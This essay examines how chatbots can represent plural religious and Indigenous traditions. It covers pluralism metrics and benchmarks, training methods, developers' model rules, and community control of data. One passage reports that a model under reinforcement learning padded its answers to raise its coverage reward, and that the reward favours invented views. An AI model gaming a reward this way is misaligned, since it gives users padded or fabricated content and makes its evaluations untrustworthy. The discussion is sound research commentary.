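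Some plants with a long history in Chinese medicine contain aristolochic acid, which damages the kidneys and causes cancer. Doctors in Belgium recognised the danger in the early 1990s, after women who had taken slimming pills containing one of these plants developed kidney failure. The harm can take years to appear, so generations of practitioners could easily have missed it. A chatbot that described the traditional use but, out of respect for the tradition, didn't mention that the plants are poisonous would endanger its users, including those who belong to the tradition.

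Dismissing a remedy untested because of its origin would be just as wrong. Around 1970, the Chinese scientist Tu Youyou was searching old medical texts for a malaria treatment. Her team's extracts of sweet wormwood gave inconsistent results. In a fourth-century handbook, Ge Hong told readers to soak the plant in water, wring it out and drink the juice, whereas practitioners of Chinese medicine usually boil herbs. Tu suspected that heat was destroying the active ingredient and tried extracting it at a lower temperature. This led to artemisinin, which has saved millions of lives and won Tu a share of the 2015 Nobel Prize. A summary that gave only the usual method of preparing herbs would have left out the detail she needed.

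Claims about history can be testable too. In 1996 two students found a skeleton about 8,500 years old near Kennewick, Washington. Several tribes claimed the man as an ancestor and asked to bury him, while a group of scientists sued to study him. Armand Minthorn, a religious leader of the Umatilla, wrote, "We already know our history." In 2004 a federal appeals court sided with the scientists, finding that the evidence, including the tribes' oral traditions, did not establish a link. In 2015 DNA showed that the man was more closely related to Native Americans than to any other living people, and the tribes buried him two years later.

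The DNA supported the tribes on kinship. But Minthorn had also written that his people did not come from another continent, and genetic evidence indicates that the ancestors of Native Americans came from Asia. A model asked where the Umatilla came from can report their account as theirs and also give the genetic evidence. Giving only one would leave out either what the Umatilla believe or what geneticists have found.

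## How to build and score answers that cover several traditions

A Hanafi who asks a chatbot whether to hold a funeral prayer for an uncle who died and was buried abroad needs one ruling. A student of Islamic law who asks the same question needs to know that the schools disagree and what each one holds. Because one answer would not suit both people, developers have to decide what kind of answer they want before they can measure whether a model gives it.

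### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three goals. Under Overton pluralism, an answer presents the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under steerable pluralism, a model answers faithfully from a named perspective when asked. Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people in a given population would. If 30% of the population would give a certain answer, the model gives it in 30% of its replies.

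The student needs Overton pluralism and the Hanafi needs steerable pluralism. Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, for example to predict how a thousand Indonesian Muslims would respond to a question, but it is a bad way to advise one person. Suppose that 90% of a country's Muslims are Shia and 10% are Sunni, and that a chatbot gives Shia or Sunni rulings at random in the same proportions. Its answers match the population exactly. But the chance that a user gets a ruling from their own branch is

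0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82,

so 18% of users get the other branch's ruling. Among Sunni users, 90% do.

A close match to a population can also hide a missing view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, illustrate this with a common measure called total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|,

where *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) are the shares of people and of model replies that give answer *y*. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have nothing in common. If people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model splits 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives an answer that one person in ten holds.

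Overton pluralism depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They call an answer correct, and in need of no alternatives, if it can be conclusively verified or nearly everyone accepts it. These definitions work better for politics than for traditions. For example, a full account of the Rama story has to include the Jain version, in which Lakshmana kills Ravana, even though few people in India would give that answer because few are Jains. The range of views on a plural tradition should come from its own texts and members rather than from a poll of the general public.

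Hardly any studies have tested whether models' answers cover the range of views within a particular community. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026, of which 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and the people whose views defined success. Four of the 29 studied Overton pluralism, and all four used a general population as the standard rather than a particular community.

### Coverage and validity

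Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for an answer that is meant to present a range of views. Let *H* be the set of views that people actually support and *M* the set of views in the model's answer. Then

coverage = |*M* ∩ *H*| ÷ |*H*|

validity = |*M* ∩ *H*| ÷ |*M*|,

where the bars count the views in a set and *M* ∩ *H* contains the views that are in both. Coverage is the share of real views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that are real.

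For example, *H* contains two rulings on the funeral prayer for an absent person, a question in the FiqhQA test by Atif and colleagues. Hanafis and Malikis do not prescribe the prayer, because they regard Muhammad's prayer for Najashi, the king of Ethiopia, as a privilege of the Prophet. Shafi'is and Hanbalis prescribe it, replying that two authentic hadiths establish the practice and that anyone who calls it a privilege needs evidence.

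An answer that gives only one of the two rulings has a coverage of 1/2 and a validity of 1. An answer that gives both rulings and an invented one, such as that the prayer is valid only on Fridays, has a coverage of 1 and a validity of 2/3. An answer that gives both rulings but names no schools scores 1 on both measures, although neither a Hanafi nor a Shafi'i could tell from it which ruling to follow.

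Attribution therefore needs its own measure. A simple one is the share of the four schools that the answer links to the right ruling.

| Answer | Coverage | Validity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not prescribed", no school named | 1/2 | 1 | 0/4 |
| Both rulings, no school named | 1 | 1 | 0/4 |
| Both rulings, with the Malikis and Shafi'is swapped | 1 | 1 | 2/4 |
| Both rulings and an invented third, all four schools correct | 1 | 2/3 | 4/4 |
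| Both rulings, all four schools correct | 1 | 1 | 4/4 |

The swapped answer may do the most harm, because it looks complete and half of its readers would follow the wrong ruling.

All these scores depend on who draws up *H*. The medieval Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya held that Muslims should pray for an absent person only if nobody prayed over the body where the person died. A model that mentioned his view would lose marks for validity under a key with only two rulings, just as if it had made the view up. The scores also depend on what counts as one view. On marriage without a guardian, the Hanafis disagree with the other three schools, so an answer that gives only the majority's ruling covers 1/2 of the rulings but 3/4 of the schools.

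Wu and Bodhwani add that evaluators must merge paraphrases. Otherwise "not prescribed", "a privilege of the Prophet" and "not for ordinary Muslims" could be counted as three views. Language models often do the scoring, but they are unreliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that they overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains and misread passages in which a writer concedes a point to the other side. For example, a model scoring answers might take Hanafis' acknowledgement that Muhammad prayed for Najashi as support for the Shafi'i ruling. People who know the tradition should check the model's scores, especially for views that are rare in its training data.

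### OvertonBench

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took the set of real views from people instead of books. Its test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are about American politics, and the rest are about topics such as family, work and religion, with questions like "Do you believe in God?" and "Is there life after death?"

The 1,208 Americans in the study matched the country's population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions in their own words and voted on at least ten other people's answers. They also read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their view. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if that group rated the model's answer at least 4 on average. The model's score is its average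 coverage over the 60 questions.

Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. A model that satisfied exactly one group per question would score 0.17, so the models did more than repeat one view. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score would still be only 0.69, which means that someone who consulted all eight would miss nearly a third of the viewpoints.

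However, some of these viewpoints belonged to one person. The published scores for a question on gay conversion therapy imply that 61 people answered it and that the software sorted them into 13 groups. Two groups contained 50 of them in total, and the other 11 groups had one person each. A model that satisfied only those 50 people would score 2/13, or 0.15. A low score on such a question is therefore weak evidence that a model leaves out views that many people share.

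Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a score that weights each group by its size. The average rises to 0.48, but a model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, higher than every model except DeepSeek V3. Weighting is fairer to models that omit one person's unusual opinion, but it also means that omitting a small community barely lowers a model's score. A test of a plural tradition could avoid both problems by using recorded schools or tellings as its viewpoints.

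The ratings may also have lowered the scores. A devout Christian might give a 3 to an answer that explains belief and unbelief equally well, because only half of it represents her view. The test would then count her view as missing even though the answer states it accurately.

### Coverage and political neutrality

A model can seem neutral without covering several viewpoints if it gives one bland, centrist answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged whether models' answers leaned towards Democrats or Republicans. Models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between neutrality and coverage was −0.41). OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on the political questions, but the earlier study ranked it the second most slanted model.

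The comparison included only seven models and 15 questions. If neutrality and coverage were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 36% of the time with seven models. The case for measuring neutrality and coverage separately therefore depends more on their definitions than on this result.

To test newer models without recruiting more people, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would have rated each answer. The predicted ratings gave GPT-5.1 a score of 0.33 on the political questions and Gemini 3 Pro a score of 0.19. For the original eight models, the predicted scores were mostly close to the human ones, but they ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while participants' ratings had ranked it seventh. A developer could use a judge like this to discard weak versions of a model during training, but should not rely on it to compare two finished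 models.

### One small model for each community

The most direct way to include several communities is to give each its own model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system in which small models are trained on text from different communities, and each model comments on the user's question. A larger general model then uses the comments in one of three ways. For Overton pluralism, it summarises all the comments. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective. For distributional pluralism, the system combines the communities' probabilities for each answer.

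The method improved results with Llama 2 models of all three sizes tested, by an average of 17.2% for the smallest and usually by more for the largest. It needs more computing power, because several models have to process every question, and it doesn't always beat a simple instruction to present several views. *VITAL* (2025), a test of pluralism on health questions, found that prompting covered more views than the modular system with every model tested, partly because the community models' comments left views out.

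For Islamic law, a developer could train one small model per school and have jurists from that school check it. But the general model can't reliably supply the view of a school that has no model of its own. The weights also matter. If the system combines probabilities, the result is

*P*(*y*) = Σ *αₖ* *Pₖ*(*y*),

where *Pₖ* is the prediction of community model *k* and *αₖ* is its weight. With four equally weighted Sunni schools, the ruling that the absent funeral prayer is not prescribed gets 2/4, or 50%. If the developer splits the Hanafi model into a Turkish one and a South Asian one, it gets 3/5, or 60%, although no jurist has changed his mind. Wu and Bodhwani warn that equal weights are sensitive to such choices. Weighting by the number of followers avoids this, but then the largest school has the most influence.

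### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single small model to list several views without being asked. They started from everyday moral situations, each with perspectives written by a language model and reviewed by people. After removing near-duplicates, they had a language model add perspectives until every situation had at least five.

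The model first learned the format from 16,000 examples. It then wrote several answers to each question, and a program scored them. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for covering the listed perspectives, up to 0.3 for not repeating itself and up to 0.2 for its format. The program matched each perspective in the answer to at most one on the list, so a vague sentence could not count as several. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

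The table compares the trained version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with other systems. The prompted models were told to give several perspectives. The middle column shows how strongly answers implied the listed perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 100, for situations kept out of training. The last column shows results on an adapted version of OvertonBench with an automated judge.

| System | Listed perspectives | OvertonBench |
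|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B on both tests. It beat GPT-5.4 only in the middle column, where the perspectives came from the same collection as its training data, whose style it had learned. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on questions with views from real people.

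The reward for avoiding repetition mattered more than its small weight suggests. Answer length stabilized with the reward, but when Fu and colleagues removed it, answers kept getting longer during training because the model could raise its coverage by padding them.

But the scoring does not measure whether each view is valid. An answer that gives both rulings on the absent funeral prayer and an invented third would earn the same full marks for coverage and variety as one that gives only the two real rulings. The scoring therefore encourages a model to include views that may not exist. Requiring at least five perspectives adds to the risk, since many legal questions have only two or three answers. A developer who adapted this method for religious law would need to let the number of views vary and subtract points for any view that no source supports.

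### Naming the school, asking and declining

Naming a school in the prompt is the cheapest way to get a steerable answer, and it works only if the model knows the school's rulings. In the FiqhQA test, where every prompt named a school, GPT-4o got fewer than half the English answers fully correct. An answer that changes with the name is not necessarily right either. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing the model's answers with independent evidence before and after the perspective is named:

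improvement = *D*(default answers, target) − *D*(steered answers, target),

where *D* is a measure of distance such as total variation. Suppose that 80% of Shafi'is in a survey would hold the absent funeral prayer, and that a model recommends it 50% of the time by default and 100% of the time for a Shafi'i. The improvement is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The model has moved in the right direction but now makes Shafi'is look more uniform than they are. (For the school's official ruling, as opposed to its followers' opinions, 100% would be correct.) Steering should also leave points of agreement alone. All the schools prohibit usury, so a model that finds a different rule for each school on that point is inventing differences.

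If the user hasn't named a tradition, the chatbot can ask. Atif and colleagues argue, without testing it, that a competent system should notice what is missing from a complicated question and ask for it. But many Muslims don't know which school they follow, and members of persecuted minorities may not want to tell a company what they believe. For a simple question, such as one about the funeral prayer, the chatbot can avoid asking by stating each ruling and the schools that hold it in one sentence. Asking makes more sense for an inheritance case, where each school's calculation could take a page.

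Some chatbots may instead guess the user's tradition. In SectEval, some models gave far more Shia answers to users who said they were from Iran. This would be right for most Iranians, but a Sunni Kurd from Iran would get the wrong branch's ruling and might not realise that the chatbot had guessed. A chatbot that guesses should at least state its guess so that the user can correct it.

Even when a user volunteers a belief, the views an answer should cover depend on what the answer is for. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views when given the user's beliefs. That is fine for a Hanafi who wants to know how to pray, but not for a Hanafi student writing an essay on all four schools.

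A model that doesn't know a ruling should decline to give one. Atif and colleagues quote a proverb among Muslim jurists that whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. Their basic prompt threatened the model with jail for a wrong answer, and a stricter one added that the user would go to prison too. The stricter prompt made GPT-4o decline more often, but in English it cut the share of questions Fanar declined from 25% to 4%. In Arabic, Fanar declined 84% of the questions under the same prompt. Threats are therefore an unreliable way to make a model cautious, though each figure comes from only 48 questions and newer models may behave differently.

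A model can also answer part of a question and decline the rest. If it is confident about three schools' rulings on the absent funeral prayer but unsure of the Maliki ruling, it can give the three and state that it is unsure of the fourth. That answer scores 3/4 for attribution and still scores 1 for validity.

### False balance and long lists

An answer can cover every view and still mislead about how much support each one has. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of views leads to false balance, in which a fringe position appears equal to a well-supported one. They suggest stating how well supported or certain each view is, though they note that models did this poorly at the time.

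Most Muslim jurists today, for example, regard bank interest as prohibited usury. A minority disagree, including Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, a former head of al-Azhar, who permitted fixed returns on bank deposits. The answer "some scholars allow interest and others forbid it" has full coverage and validity, but it wrongly suggests an even split. Adding "most" and "a minority" corrects this and barely lengthens the answer.

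An answer can also list too many versions. Someone who asks how Ravana dies doesn't need a paragraph on every telling of the Rama story. The answer can group tellings by what happens in them. Rama kills Ravana in most, but Lakshmana kills him in Jain tellings such as Vimalasuri's. A different question would need different groups, since tellings with the same account of Ravana's death may differ on Sita's birth. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't instruct a model to give a fixed number of perspectives, such as five, which would be too many for a question about Ravana's death and too few for a general question about how the tellings differ.

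### Religious groups that want an answer from their own creed

Some religious organisations want chatbots to state their faith's teaching clearly and have built tests to measure this. For its AI Christian Benchmark, The Gospel Coalition asked seven models seven basic questions, such as "Who is Jesus?" According to Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions*, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had the highest ratings and Meta's Llama usually had the lowest.

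The benchmark's main example is whether Jesus rose from the dead. DeepSeek called the Resurrection foundational to Christianity, "considered fact by believers and a highly probable event by many scholars". Llama answered that there is limited empirical evidence from a historical standpoint. The two models partly answered different questions, one about what Christians believe and the other about what historians can establish. A full answer would cover both and explain that scholars disagree about the Resurrection, often along religious lines. DeepSeek's phrase "many scholars" leaves out that disagreement.

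Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for such tests in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*. They work mainly at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, and they argue that models act as "instruments of digital catechesis", or religious instruction, because people increasingly bring moral and spiritual questions to them. If this is right, an answer that lists five religions' views also teaches that faith is a choice among options. A parent who wants a child to learn one faith well could reasonably object.

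Steerable pluralism can meet much of this demand. A church can instruct its own chatbot to answer from its creed, and a believer can ask a general chatbot to do the same. Neither requires the chatbot to give that creed's answer to everyone else. Creed-based tests can check whether the church would accept the steered answer. AI and Faith, a network of religious and technology experts, recommends that a Christian benchmark represent specific, well-defined tasks. "Explain the Resurrection to a Catholic preparing for confirmation" is such a task, unlike the broader "answer questions about Christianity".

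This reply is weaker for people who don't name a tradition, and they are the people an evangelical organisation most wants to reach. Someone who asks "Who is Jesus?" may be a curious atheist, a lapsed Catholic or a Muslim. The Gospel Coalition's own principle is that answers about a tradition should follow the consensus of its adherents. A chatbot can apply it here by explaining, in terms each group would accept, that Christians worship Jesus as the Son of God and Muslims honour him as a prophet. A believer may still want the chatbot to say which group is right, but a general-purpose chatbot can't do that for one religion without refusing it to the others.

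### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should handle contested questions. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to describe the significant views fairly, explain how much support each has, and give better-supported views more attention. If a user asks for a particular group's view, the model should present it faithfully from reliable sources, without softening it. OpenAI's default is close to Overton pluralism, with steerable pluralism on request.

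Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar default. Claude should give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral wording and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It should also be able to make the case for a view in terms that people who hold it would recognise. Anthropic rejects false balance and wants Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Claude may also explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it, so it can answer a Catholic's question about purgatory without repeated disclaimers.

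The companies differ mainly in how they decide what deserves balance. OpenAI's rule depends on how much support a view has. In a scientific dispute, support mostly means evidence, but for the absent funeral prayer it could mean the number of schools on each side, which is equal, or the number of followers, which would favour the Hanafis and Malikis. Anthropic's rule depends on why people disagree, and calls for balance where informed people differ over values or ambiguous evidence. The schools' dispute over the two hadiths fits that description well, however many followers each school has.

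Written aims don't always produce measurable changes. Meta wanted Llama 4 to articulate both sides of contentious issues, but Llama 4 scored 0.38 on OvertonBench, about the same as the older Llama 3.3, which scored 0.40. Asking for "both sides" also doesn't suit a tradition with four schools or dozens of tellings. A rule about contested questions helps only if the model can identify which questions are contested. It won't help a model that has learned only the Hanafi ruling on the absent funeral prayer, so developers also need to test whether the model can state that the schools disagree.

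## Community control of sources and models

Training a model on more text can give it more versions of a tradition, but some communities do not want everything they know in a training set. In 1940, Pitjantjatjara men in central Australia showed the anthropologist Charles Mountford sites and ceremonies that they keep secret from women and uninitiated men. He described them in his 1976 book *Nomads of the Australian Desert*. Members of the Pitjantjatjara Council went to court, arguing that the men had spoken to him in confidence, and a judge stopped the sale of the book in the Northern Territory. Libraries elsewhere could still hold copies, and a developer could scan one and train a model on it without knowing about the case.

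Some restrictions depend on the season or the family. Navajo storytellers traditionally tell Coyote stories only in winter, and many Māori families regard a genealogy as belonging to the descendants, who decide when to share it.

A chatbot has trouble following such rules because the same model answers everybody. It can't check whether a user is an initiated man, and developers can't reliably remove a story from a trained model without retraining it. By contrast, the archive software Mukurtu, which began as a project with the Warumungu people of Tennant Creek in Australia, lets a community limit each item to certain people, such as women or the members of one family. A chatbot with retrieval could search only the items that a logged-in user may see, so restricted material is much safer in such an archive than in pretraining text.

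### CARE, labels and Māori data sovereignty

The best-known general rules for Indigenous data are the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Many scientists already followed the FAIR principles, which aim to make data easy to find and reuse, but the alliance was concerned that open data can benefit others without benefiting the people it came from.

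To follow CARE, someone assembling a training set would find out which people each text came from, ask those with authority over it for permission, and agree on what the community gets in return. They would also record the source of every document so that they could find and remove a text on request. CARE is not law, though a university or funder can make it a condition of a grant. Companies that copy public web pages have usually not agreed to follow it.

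The Local Contexts project, founded in 2010, gives communities labels to attach to individual recordings, photographs and texts. Some labels restrict an item to a season, to women or men, or to non-commercial use, and communities can adapt the wording. The Library of Congress displays such labels with 1890 wax cylinder recordings of Passamaquoddy people in Maine. One label is a request not to use the recordings commercially, so a company that respected it would leave them out of the training data for a model it planned to sell.

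The labels inform people of a community's wishes but have no legal force of their own. They are also easily lost, because a label is usually an icon and a short notice beside the item, and programs that extract the main text of a web page often discard whatever surrounds it. Developers who later filter the text may never know that the item had a label.

Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, published six principles in 2018. Under the principle of *rangatiratanga* (authority), Māori control data from and about Māori, and such data should stay in New Zealand whenever possible. The principles don't bind foreign companies, but the Open University's *Cultural Case Study* asks students whether OpenAI would have had to move some of its training equipment to New Zealand to comply.

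They also go further than ordinary privacy law, which mainly protects individuals. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, the Māori computer scientist Kevin Shedlock calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea. He says information about a family or tribe is collective, and many people hold it at once. So one speaker's signature on a consent form may not be enough.

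### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has built speech technology along these lines. According to a media release from RNZ, the national public broadcaster, Te Hiku Media dates from 1990 and belongs collectively to five *iwi* (tribes). Its archive has more than 30 years of recordings, including about 1,000 hours of speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language.

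Transcribing the archive by hand would have taken far too long. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how Te Hiku and a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, set out to automate the work. To train a speech recogniser, they needed recordings matched with exact text, so in 2018 Te Hiku asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud through a website. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours in ten days. The Spinoff reports that everyone whose material Te Hiku uses gave full consent and keeps ownership of it.

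*Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) reports that the recogniser reached 92% accuracy for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. If those figures count words, it gets about one Māori word in twelve wrong. That is accurate enough for searching an archive, but quotations from elders would still need checking. In 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million for a seven-year project called Papa Reo, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media Launch 'Rongo'*. Te Hiku has since added a synthetic voice and a pronunciation app, and it wants Papa Reo to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools.

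Te Hiku releases its work under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It rejects open-source licences, which let anyone use software for almost any purpose, because few Māori have the money and computers to profit from free software as large companies can. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku's licence bans uses such as discrimination and surveillance. According to ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, the licence also covers partnerships with outside organisations, and every product must benefit Māori.

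Under the version of Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* that covers its transcription service, people who submit recordings remain guardians of those recordings. They may let Te Hiku use the recordings to improve the service if the *tikanga* (custom) attached to the data allows it. An outside company can't work out in advance what custom allows, so it has to ask. This seems deliberate, since *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, an article on Te Hiku in a Māori studies journal, treats Māori self-determination as a way of life rather than a set of legal clauses.

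Unlike the CARE principles, the licence can bind people, but only those who accept it in exchange for Te Hiku's data or tools. It does not bind a company that gets Māori speech from other sources.

### The objection to Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori, which is more than Te Hiku's archive contains. The true amount may be much smaller. OpenAI's paper on Whisper found that most of one set of recordings labelled as Welsh was in English, because software had misidentified the language.

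Four members of Te Hiku's team responded with the essay *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where OpenAI had found its Indigenous data and "who gave them the right to create a derived work from that data" (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI had also released Whisper openly, so other companies could build Māori services on it and sell them back to Māori.

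Whisper's defenders can argue that free tools help people learn and use a threatened language. The experts Chandran interviewed accept that such technology can help revive languages, but fear that collecting speech without consent could distort Indigenous cultures. Defenders can also argue that much of the audio was already public, but someone who agreed to a radio interview in 1995 did not agree to help train a commercial product.

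Better accuracy would not resolve the objection. Best of AI's *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the essay, reports that Te Hiku trained Whisper further on Māori and New Zealand English and greatly reduced its errors, but would still not use the retrained model in a product. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI consult Māori and retrain Whisper without their language. A reply pointed out that the request was on the page for an English-only version. Even if OpenAI agreed, people who had already downloaded the multilingual model could keep using it.

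Other Māori projects have since put similar limits on who controls their work. By May 2026 the researcher Te Taka Keegan had a synthetic voice based on a speaker named Katipa, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values*. He was discussing guardianship of the voice with her three iwi (Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa) instead of releasing it publicly. A Wellington company had donated a year of hosting and computing power, after which the voice will need other support. Te Hiku faces a similar problem because Papa Reo's seven years of government funding, which began in 2020, are nearly over.

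### Sacred texts as data

Developers working with small languages often depend on missionary translations. Hutchinson, a researcher at Google, searched the main archive of language-technology papers in 2023. The word "bible" produced between 1,920 and 3,890 results, depending on the search, and "quran" between 291 and 547. "Vedas" produced no more than 51, and the Daoist canon none. He closely examined 88 papers mentioning the Bible, and 48% of them concerned Indigenous languages. Researchers mostly described the Bible as large, convenient and available in many languages, and seldom mentioned that it is sacred.

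One part of Hutchinson's argument is that believers may object to how researchers treat their scripture, regardless of what the resulting software does. Many Muslims consider any translation of the Quran problematic, yet none of the papers he surveyed that test translation software on the Quran discussed the ethics of doing so.

The other part concerns why the translations exist. Missionaries made many of them to win converts, often under colonial rule, and some made schooling or medical care conditional on conversion. The Kenyan legal scholar Makau Mutua argues that the arrival of Christianity and Islam amounted to cultural genocide for Indigenous peoples, whose religion is part of nearly everything they do. Hutchinson thinks this description fits some cases but is too strong for others. He asks whether researchers who use or pay for these translations are contributing to such a project.

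He doesn't propose a ban or try to weigh the harm against the benefits of the software. He wants researchers to consult the communities concerned, consider whether an action is right as well as whether it is useful, and state their own religious background. (He states his own lack of training in religious studies.)

A community can also come to regard a translation as its own. Hutchinson notes that some Indigenous communities use Bible translations to keep their languages alive, and that recordings of the Bible in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, still follow the community's customs about the voices of the dead. Most Tangkhul people are now Christian and may well regard the Tangkhul Bible as theirs. The history of conversion is a reason to ask today's speakers what they want, including those who never converted, but it doesn't determine their answers.

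The law often gives control of text in a language to someone other than its speakers. Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, trained translation systems on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses' texts with roughly 100,000 sentences in each of about 300 languages. In 2023 lawyers advised Masakhane that this infringed copyright. Masakhane asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they refused. Copyright therefore let a US-based church stop African researchers from using text in African languages, while the speakers of those languages had no comparable power over the church.

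Masakhane also makes its own data. In 2022 its members released news translations covering 16 African languages and found that a few thousand good translated sentences could greatly improve a large translation model. People who speak the languages chose and checked the text. News does not preserve rival versions of a ritual or epic, but it gives developers an alternative to scripture as training text.

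### Models built by states

Several governments have backed models for their own languages. The Qatar Computing Research Institute developed Fanar, and the Saudi Data and AI Authority developed ALLaM, which the state-owned company Humain turned into a chatbot in 2025. These developers can hire local experts and decide for themselves what makes a good answer in Arabic.

So far, local development has not given Arabic models better knowledge of Islamic law. Abdelaal and colleagues found that Arabic-specialised models did not surpass the best general ones on IslamicMMLU. On the FiqhQA test, Fanar did worse than GPT-4o in English and no better in Arabic, though its English scores were more even across the four Sunni schools. These comparisons are not quite fair to local developers, because the leading general models are usually much larger and cost far more to train. Testing Arabic and general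 models of the same size would show more clearly what difference local development makes.

A state model could also give one version official standing. When Egypt wanted a uniform Quran for its schools in the 1920s, it chose the Hafs reading, and most digital copies now derive from that choice. A ministry that put one chatbot in every classroom could do the same for a school of law or an account of national history. Saudi Arabia's Shia minority would have reason to worry if officials from another branch of Islam chose all the sources and graders. There is no good evidence yet that ALLaM or Fanar has had this effect. The Arabic-specialised models that Abdelaal and colleagues tested leaned slightly towards Hanafi rulings rather than the Hanbali ones that prevail in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and the lean could easily be due to chance.

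Such models can increase the variety of answers across the world while reducing it within a country. If Qataris use Fanar and Indonesians use their own model, the world has more default answers than if everyone used ChatGPT. But if all schools in a country must use the same model, students there may encounter fewer versions than before.

Community projects carry a similar risk on a smaller scale. Te Hiku's pronunciation app teaches what Scoop's headline calls "correct pronunciation". In NIRS News' *Maori led program shows how AI can keep Indigenous languages alive*, Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs Te Hiku, says one aim is to remove the influence of English, which he distinguishes from natural change in the language. But Māori also has dialects. The sound that most speakers write and pronounce as *ng* is *n* for the Tūhoe people and *k* in the far south, so an app with one standard could mark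 a Tūhoe child wrong for using her own dialect. Te Hiku's partners are aware of the problem, and the terms in RNZ's release provide for a review of how well the tools handle dialects. The terms also forbid any reuse of the recordings beyond what the parties agreed.

### Faith leaders and AI companies in 2026

Religious leaders have also begun to meet the largest developers. The Faith-AI Covenant is a series of roundtables run by the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, based in Geneva, and Precognition, a firm led by the British politician and former technology executive Joanna Shields. According to *Plans for Global Roundtables Focus on Moral Boundaries of AI*, the first was held in private in New York on 30 April 2026.

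OpenAI and Anthropic attended the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable in New York. International Business Times UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* names eleven religious organisations that took part. Five were Christian, counting the Latter-day Saints, and the others included the New York Board of Rabbis, the Sikh Coalition and the Hindu Temple Society of North America. Only one, Masjid Muhammad, was Muslim, although OpenAI estimates that about 45% of ChatGPT's religious requests concern Islam. The list includes no Shia or Indigenous organisation, but it is incomplete, since the article also mentions other invited participants.

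Later meetings brought in other regions. The organisers planned one in Paris for 26 June, according to Paris Guardian's *IAFSC organises meeting tomorrow for 'Faith and AI Compass Covenant' initiative*. The third, in Nairobi on 13 October, included the All Africa Conference of Churches, the Evangelical Alliance of Kenya and Muslim leaders. Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026) reports that they discussed how AI represents African languages and values, as well as child safety and extremism. A fourth was due in Singapore on 4 December, according to Al Bayan's *سنغافورة تستضيف غداً الاجتماع الرابع لمبادرة ميثاق بوصلة الإيمان والذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Planned meetings in China and India had not yet taken place.

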